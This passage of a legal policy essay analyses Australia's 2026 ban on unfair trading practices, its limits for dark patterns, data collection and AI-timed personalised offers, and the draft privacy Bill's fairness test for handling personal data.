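Supporters of the ban sometimes understated the case for leaving the law unchanged. CPRC itself thought that adding unrequested extras to a shopping cart, or falsely claiming that stock was scarce, could breach the law on misleading conduct. Several of Kemp's best examples also involve misleading statements. She wrote that the "never sell" promises deserved scrutiny under the ACL, and described Ovia's advertising screen as misleading, or at least deeply confusing. The screen stated in bold that Ovia did not share with advertisers the health information users entered. The sentence before it stated that Ovia's "advertising partners" might use data about users' health, fertility and pregnancy. A regulator could test such cases in court under existing law.

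Kemp replied in 2022 that other designs could be unfair without meeting the criteria of the existing law. She cited no case in her article in which a court had said so, but the Treasury's paper described one. The ACCC had sued the health insurer Medibank because it had stopped covering certain out-of-pocket costs of tests in hospital without notifying members. The ACCC lost, and then lost its appeal in 2018. Justice Beach accepted that Medibank had acted harshly and was prepared to conclude that it had acted unfairly, but held that this was "not enough to establish statutory unconscionability".

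The Treasury also described a case in which silence did not count as misleading. The electricity retailer AGL South Australia raised its rates in 2013 without giving customers some relevant information, and the Federal Court held that customers had no reasonable expectation of receiving it.

These cases are good evidence against the claim that existing law is enough, because the Medibank judgment depended on the difference between unfair and unconscionable conduct. Neither case involved a dark pattern, though. The dark patterns in CPRC's evidence that come closest to them are long cancellation processes and "confirmshaming", in which a website words the refusal so that people feel foolish for choosing it. A business can do both without saying anything false. Much of the fertility-app evidence better supports enforcing the law Australia already had than introducing a ban.

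### Would businesses know what the ban prohibits?

Unfairness is partly a matter of opinion, and the Treasury warned that a badly drafted ban could create uncertainty and discourage innovation. Manwaring, who supported a ban, shared part of this concern. She argued that when technology changes, broad rules often give businesses and consumers no guidance in advance, and that this had already happened with the law on unconscionable conduct. She also accepted that banning every form of influence would be unrealistic, because sellers have always tried to influence customers.

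Cheong replied that the European test was less foreign than it looked, because Australian courts already dealt with ideas such as materiality. She proposed judging a business by an objective standard of honest practice in its field. Manwaring pointed to the list of examples, and to powers for regulators to stop and review new practices and to make companies disclose what they were doing. The list would help a designer who wants to know whether a cancellation process is lawful, but it would help less with a new technique. That technique would fall under the general ban, and its legality would remain uncertain until a regulator or court acted.

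European experience supports both sides. According to the European Commission's proposal for a *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a review of EU consumer law found that the law's principle-based approach gave the market the certainty it needed. The review also found gaps and legal uncertainties that significantly affected consumers and businesses. The Commission now proposes to replace the 2005 directive, which Kemp and Cheong had both recommended as a model. This suggests that businesses can operate under a general fairness rule for two decades, but that such a rule alone does not keep up with new practices.

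More precise rules can also create problems. The European directive applies a different standard when a practice affects a vulnerable group. Cheong cited the Australian consumer law scholars Jeannie Paterson and Gerard Brody, who warned that this could reduce vulnerability to "a simplistic all or nothing inquiry". They still saw a use for such a rule against marketing that inexperienced consumers misunderstand. The fertility apps show why their warning matters, because a confident adult may be able to judge a pop-up on a shopping site but much less able to judge one just after a miscarriage.

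The replies weaken the objection but do not remove it. How much uncertainty remains depends a good deal on how carefully Parliament defines unfairness and how much guidance the regulator gives.

### Should privacy law deal with data instead?

Kemp's own study, *Your Body, Our Data*, gives this objection some support because it called mainly for changes to privacy law. These included a clearer definition of personal information, limits on how long companies keep it and a requirement that data practices be "fair and reasonable". That requirement would take account of how sensitive the information is and what the consumer would reasonably expect, so a company could not rely only on notice and implied consent. On this view, Parliament could use the unfair trading ban for prices and subscriptions and privacy law for data.

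Privacy law often depends on people making choices on screens that companies design. In 2023 the government was considering proposals that would let people opt out of some uses of their data. Kemp argued that the Ovia and Pregnancy+ screens showed how little the right to opt out would protect people, because a company could word, colour and arrange the options to get the answer it wanted. This is a convincing reason for a rule on design, although Parliament could put the rule in the Privacy Act instead of the ACL.

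Weak enforcement is another reason not to rely on privacy law alone. The Privacy Act already requires companies to collect information from the person concerned unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. Kemp argued that an app breaks this rule when it buys extra details about its users from a data broker, since it could ask them. She wrote in 2023 that nobody had ever enforced the rule against a company for this practice, and called for better funding for the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). She also cited a 2020 OAIC survey that found 72 per cent of Australians were uncomfortable with businesses sharing their personal information with other organisations. A ban in the ACL would let the ACCC act as well, but it is not obvious that adding a second regulator would solve the lack of enforcement.

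The answer to the objection is strongest for manipulative screens and weakest for hidden data sharing. A regulator can ask whether Pregnancy+ distorted the user's choice by presenting Gold as the better membership. But What to Expect does not ask the user to choose anything when it buys information from a broker, so a test based on distorted decisions would be hard to apply to that purchase.

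## The 2026 Act, data collection and AI-driven personalisation

The Treasury's November 2024 design would have required a regulator to prove "material" detriment. The government dropped that word before publishing a draft law, and widened the test again two months later.

### From the exposure draft to the Act

The government released the exposure draft on 9 February 2026 and took comments for two weeks. Under the Treasury's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026), a business would break the law if its conduct was likely to "unreasonably manipulate" a consumer or unreasonably distort the environment in which the consumer made a decision. The conduct would also have to cause detriment or be likely to.

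Consumer groups thought the draft too narrow. The Parliamentary Library's briefing for members of Parliament, *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026), quotes a joint submission by CPRC and others. They wanted a plain statement that businesses must not engage in unfair practices. They also said that the draft concentrated on the sale and neglected what happens afterwards, and that its examples left out practices the Treasury itself had identified. The Australian Industry Group, a business lobby, worried that the draft was too broad. It argued that if wasted time counted as detriment, businesses could not tell whether a court might later condemn ordinary urgency messages or website design changes.

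The government introduced the Bill on 1 April with several changes, which the lawyers Hunter and Ta (2026) describe in *'Don't be a jerk laws' introduced into Parliament*. The government removed "unreasonably" from the manipulation part of the test but kept it for distortion. It lengthened the list of examples, which now mentions digital interfaces. It also added a clause to stop courts from reading the ACL's more specific rules as limits on the general ban.

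Under the Bill's new opening sentence, a person must not "engage in unfair trading practices". The sentence adds little, although it resembles the statement the consumer groups had asked for. Dundas Lawyers' *Overview of the Unfair Trading Practices Bill 2026* reproduces the wording, under which a person engages in such practices "if, and only if" their conduct meets the two-part test. A practice that most people would call unfair therefore stays lawful under this section unless it manipulates or distorts and also causes detriment.

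Removing "unreasonably" may also matter less than it seems. The explanatory memorandum, the government's official guide to the Bill, describes manipulation as "wrongful interference" that changes what consumers do against their interests. It excludes marketing that is legitimate, reasonable or "generally accepted". The phrase "generally accepted" could make cases about data harder to win. Kemp had argued that weak privacy terms are common because competition does not discourage them. A company might therefore defend preselected data sharing by showing that its whole industry does it. The ACCC could reply that customers have not accepted a practice they don't know about, and that the exclusion is in the memorandum, not the section.

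The House of Representatives passed the Bill on 14 May and a Senate committee began an inquiry. In CPRC's *Make unfair illegal* (2026), 20 consumer organisations urged the Senate to pass the Bill as soon as possible. They also asked for changes, including naming lead generation, the collection of people's contact details for sales pitches, as an example of unfair conduct. Their definition included failing to disclose clearly the main purpose of collecting or sharing personal information, which is close to Kemp's idea of a concealed data practice. The submission gives the organisations' position and is not evidence of what Kemp, a member of CPRC's research committee, thought of the Bill.

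Parliament passed the Bill on 2 July 2026, and the Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026) confirmed that the ban would start on 1 July 2027. Law firms do not list lead generation among the examples in their accounts of the Act.

### What the Act prohibits

The ban, in section 28B of the ACL, covers conduct "in connection with" supplying goods or services to a consumer, or offering to supply them. According to DLA Piper's *Australia introduces new unfair trading practices laws* (2026), the government meant this phrase to include conduct after a sale, such as making it hard for customers to use what they have bought. This partly addresses the consumer groups' complaint about the draft.

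The conduct must also manipulate the consumer or unreasonably distort the environment in which they make decisions, or be likely to do either. The Allens lawyers Thompson, Hick and colleagues explain in *Australia's new unfair trading practices regime* that exploiting a common bias can be manipulation, and that a regulator does not have to prove the business was dishonest or intended to manipulate anyone. The memorandum describes distortion as leading people into transactions they would otherwise be unlikely to make, or obstructing decisions such as seeking a refund.

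The memorandum refers here to "economic decisions", while the section refers only to "a decision". This matters for privacy, because a company could argue that someone who leaves a tracking switch on has made no economic decision. The section's wording gives the ACCC the stronger argument.

The last requirement is actual or likely detriment, "whether financial or otherwise". The memorandum's examples include wasted time, frustration and reduced choice. Business groups had asked the government to count only material detriment, or only financial loss, but it refused. The Parliamentary Library notes that courts have also taken distress and embarrassment into account in unconscionable conduct cases.

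Loss of privacy could fit this wording, but the word "likely" leaves this uncertain. If a company's data sharing gave each customer a one-in-a-hundred chance of identity theft, customers would be worse off, but a court would probably not call the theft likely. The ACCC would have to persuade the court that exposure to the risk is itself a detriment, as Kemp had argued.

The Act lists conduct that may breach the ban:

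- impeding a consumer's ability to use legal rights or seek remedies;
- failing to disclose material information;
- disclosing it in a way that is, for example, complex, unclear, untimely or overwhelming;
- creating an environment, including through interface design, that puts unreasonable pressure on a consumer or obstructs their decision.

None of these examples mentions personal data, and conduct on the list is lawful unless it meets the full test. But the example about failing to disclose goes further than section 18, which does not usually require a business to volunteer information.

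For a company, the maximum penalty is the greater of $100 million and three times the benefit it gained. If a court cannot determine the benefit, the maximum is the greater of $100 million and 30 per cent of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach. This could matter in data cases, because it is hard to say how much of an advertising business's income came from one unfair consent screen. Individuals face up to $2.5 million. A Law Council of Australia committee had argued that such a broad rule should not carry fines.

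### Who the ban leaves out

The ban applies to small and large traders in most industries, and a government minister described the planned ban as "economy wide" in a December 2025 speech (Treasury, 2025). It does not protect companies, or people who buy something in the course of running a business. The government consulted until 10 July 2026 on protecting small businesses and franchisees, and Thompson and colleagues reported that it hoped to bring legislation to Parliament later in the year. For now, small businesses get only some of the Act's narrower protections, such as the rules on cancelling subscriptions.

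The larger gap is financial services, which a separate Act regulates. The consumer groups gave the example of investment apps that use game-like features and dark patterns to get people to invest. The gap also includes some of the conduct that worried Kemp, such as lenders judging applicants by where they shop or drink. The government says it is exploring closer alignment with the states and the financial regulator, but has not committed to the matching ban the groups requested.

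### Three ways of collecting data

Courts cannot apply section 28B to conduct before July 2027, so any view of how it would treat a particular practice is analysis, not settled law.

A single pre-ticked box for data sharing, next to a clear explanation, might well be lawful. Piper Alderman's *Detail of unfair trading practices prohibitions released* quotes the draft memorandum to show that one dark pattern may not be enough on its own to breach the prohibition. The prohibition is much more likely to apply to the weather app discussed earlier, because its default switch and its list of 150 firms together obstruct the user's decision.

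The ACCC would find it easier to prove detriment to users who protected their data than to those who didn't. A user who spends ten minutes turning off the switches has plainly wasted time, which counts as detriment. Someone who never notices the switches has wasted no time, even though 150 firms now have their browsing history. If a court accepted only the wasted time as detriment, the app could comply by adding a "refuse all" button and leaving the default on.

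Demands for excess data at sign-up are harder to challenge. The Act does not expressly prohibit a shop from refusing to sell a pair of socks until the customer creates an account and gives a date of birth. The Parliamentary Library thought the general ban might cover forced accounts that create needless friction at the checkout or coerce people into disclosing data unrelated to the purchase. The case against the shop is stronger if it makes the demand only after the customer has filled a cart and typed in an address, because leaving then wastes that effort.

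But a shop that states its demand for data on the first page has not hidden anything or confused anyone. The customer may dislike the demand, much as they may dislike a high price, and can shop elsewhere. The ban covers how a business gets customers to make a decision, and does not limit the business to collecting only the data it needs.

A data broker that has no dealings with the public will probably fall outside the ban. It sells data to businesses, so the ACCC would first have to connect its conduct with someone else's supply to a consumer. The section does not expressly require the offender to be the supplier, so a firm that tricks people into giving their phone numbers to a solar-panel seller might be closely enough connected to the seller's supply. But when a broker quietly buys records from other companies, no consumer is making a decision that it could manipulate.

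A company that buys data from a broker is more exposed to legal action. The ACCC could argue that What to Expect, the pregnancy app in Kemp's study, distorted people's choice to use it by burying material information about its outside data sources in an overwhelming document. But if the ACCC won, the company might only have to put the same information in a short notice, and could then keep buying the data. Kemp warned of this kind of outcome in 2021.

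### An offer timed by AI

AI-driven personalisation uses machine-learning predictions about a person to choose the offers, prices, messages or interface they see. For example, a meditation app might record when each user opens it, how long they stay and how they type, then use a model to predict when they are most likely to buy. If the model predicts that one woman is most likely to buy after midnight, following several nights of bad sleep, the app could offer her a $120 annual plan at that time with a discount that ends in ten minutes.

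The painkiller advertising in Kemp's 2020 article was a cruder version of this. Under the Act's wording, the meditation app is a stronger case than any of the three above, because the app is selling the woman a service, the money she spends is an obvious detriment if she would not otherwise have bought the plan, and exploiting a bias can be manipulation.

The company would answer that sellers have always timed their offers, as when a shop moves umbrellas to the door on a wet day. But rain gives customers a reason to want an umbrella, while exhaustion only makes the woman worse at judging whether she wants the plan. A court could use that difference to distinguish wrongful interference from good timing.

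The case would be hard to prove. When a website shows everyone the same dark pattern, a customer can take a screenshot and a researcher can repeat the visit. CPRC found that Boohoo's countdown was unreliable by visiting the site twice. But the woman sees what looks like an ordinary discount, with no sign of why it appeared that night, so she has no reason to complain. An investigator who opens a test account will not have her history and may never see the offer.

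The company's own staff may not know why the model selected that moment. They may have trained it only to increase sales, not to identify tired people, and it may combine hundreds of signals, none labelled as a vulnerability. Lack of intent is no defence, but the ACCC would still have to establish what the model was responding to, and it might fail if the company had not kept the model's inputs and the version in use at the time.

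It would then need to show that the timing made a difference. Suppose 2 per cent of users buy when the offer appears at a random time, and 5 per cent buy when the model chooses the time. If the timing deters nobody, it caused about three in every five of those later purchases, although nobody can identify which ones. Because the Act covers conduct that is *likely* to manipulate and harm consumers, a court may accept this kind of statistical evidence without proof of how the timing affected a particular consumer. The ACCC had no such data in its second Google case. Companies often run these comparisons to improve their sales, so the best evidence may be in their own files, and the ACCC can use its investigative powers to look for it.

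The Treasury considers the ACL generally well adapted to AI. That seems right for the wording of the new ban, which applies to a manipulative offer whether a person or a model chose it. It is less convincing for enforcement, because the Act does not require companies to keep records of what their models showed to whom.

A separate change to privacy law will help only a little. From 10 December 2026, organisations may have to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. The meditation app could argue that the timing of a discount does not affect users' rights or interests significantly enough. Even if it lost that argument, it would have to give users only a general description in its privacy policy.

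The Act contains no specific rule on personalised prices, although CPRC had asked the government to regulate them or set a date for considering regulation. A company may still use someone's browsing history or type of phone to set a higher price, unless it misleads them or the ACCC can prove that the practice meets the general test.

### The draft privacy Bill

On 31 August 2026 the government published a second draft law that deals with data more directly. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026) would prohibit organisations covered by the Privacy Act from collecting, using or disclosing personal information unless doing so is lawful and "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". An organisation would have to consider seven matters:

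- whether a reasonable person would expect the practice;
- whether it relates to the organisation's functions or activities;
- whether the organisation is transparent about its methods and purposes;
- whether less information, or information that is not personal, would do;
- whether the person has a genuine choice;
- the effect on privacy and the risk of harm, and whether they are proportionate to the benefits;
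- for a child, the child's best interests as a primary consideration.

No single matter is decisive. The draft would also require consent before an organisation collects sensitive information or trades personal information. Trading means disclosing the information for payment or direct marketing. Consent could still be implied, but it would have to be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous. *Privacy Reform* (2026), the accompanying consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, explains that pre-ticked boxes would probably not be enough, and that consent is unlikely to be voluntary if the interface makes refusing unreasonably difficult.

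These rules would change the answer in several of the cases above. The weather app would need consent to sell browsing histories to advertisers, and its preselected switch would probably not count as consent. The regulator would not have to prove that anyone had suffered detriment. The sock shop would have to consider whether it could make the sale without a date of birth, which it could. Subject to some exceptions, a data broker would need consent from each person whose information it sells, even though it never deals with those people.

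The draft's effect on the meditation app is less certain. The draft treats an inference as a form of collection, so a company whose app inferred from someone's behaviour that they had insomnia would probably be collecting health information and would need consent. If the app's model predicted only that a user tends to buy after midnight, the company could argue that it had inferred nothing about her health. The draft partly addresses this, since it also covers ordinary data that a company uses as sensitive information. If that provision didn't apply, the offer would have to pass the fair and reasonable test, where a user's reasonable expectations would count against the company.

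The draft adopts much of what Kemp proposed in her 2023 study of fertility apps, including a fairness test and a clearer definition of personal information. Transparency is only one of seven matters in the fairness test, so a company could not rely on notice alone. The new definition would cover data that singles out a person without naming them, which probably includes the advertising identifier that Pregnancy+ used to track its Gold members.

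The draft falls short of Kemp's proposals in other places. The new right to have data erased would apply only to large digital platforms, such as social media and search services, so most fertility apps would probably not have to offer it. The draft also generally does not count the transfer of customer records in the sale of a business as a trade, which is the same exception that Kemp criticised in "never sell" promises. The buyer and seller would not need consent under the trading rule, though they would still have to satisfy the fair and reasonable test.

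The government has overstated the draft test. In the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), it promised that companies could "no longer justify collecting more information than they need". Under the draft, a company may weigh need against other considerations, including its own benefit. The privacy consultants Crompton and Shao (2026) saw "only the potential" for a genuine improvement. Much would depend on how well the OAIC enforced the test.

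The Bill is still a draft with no start date. Submissions closed on 18 September 2026, and the Attorney-General's Department describes it as subject to further consideration by government. The unfair trading ban may therefore take effect before the fairness test for data does.
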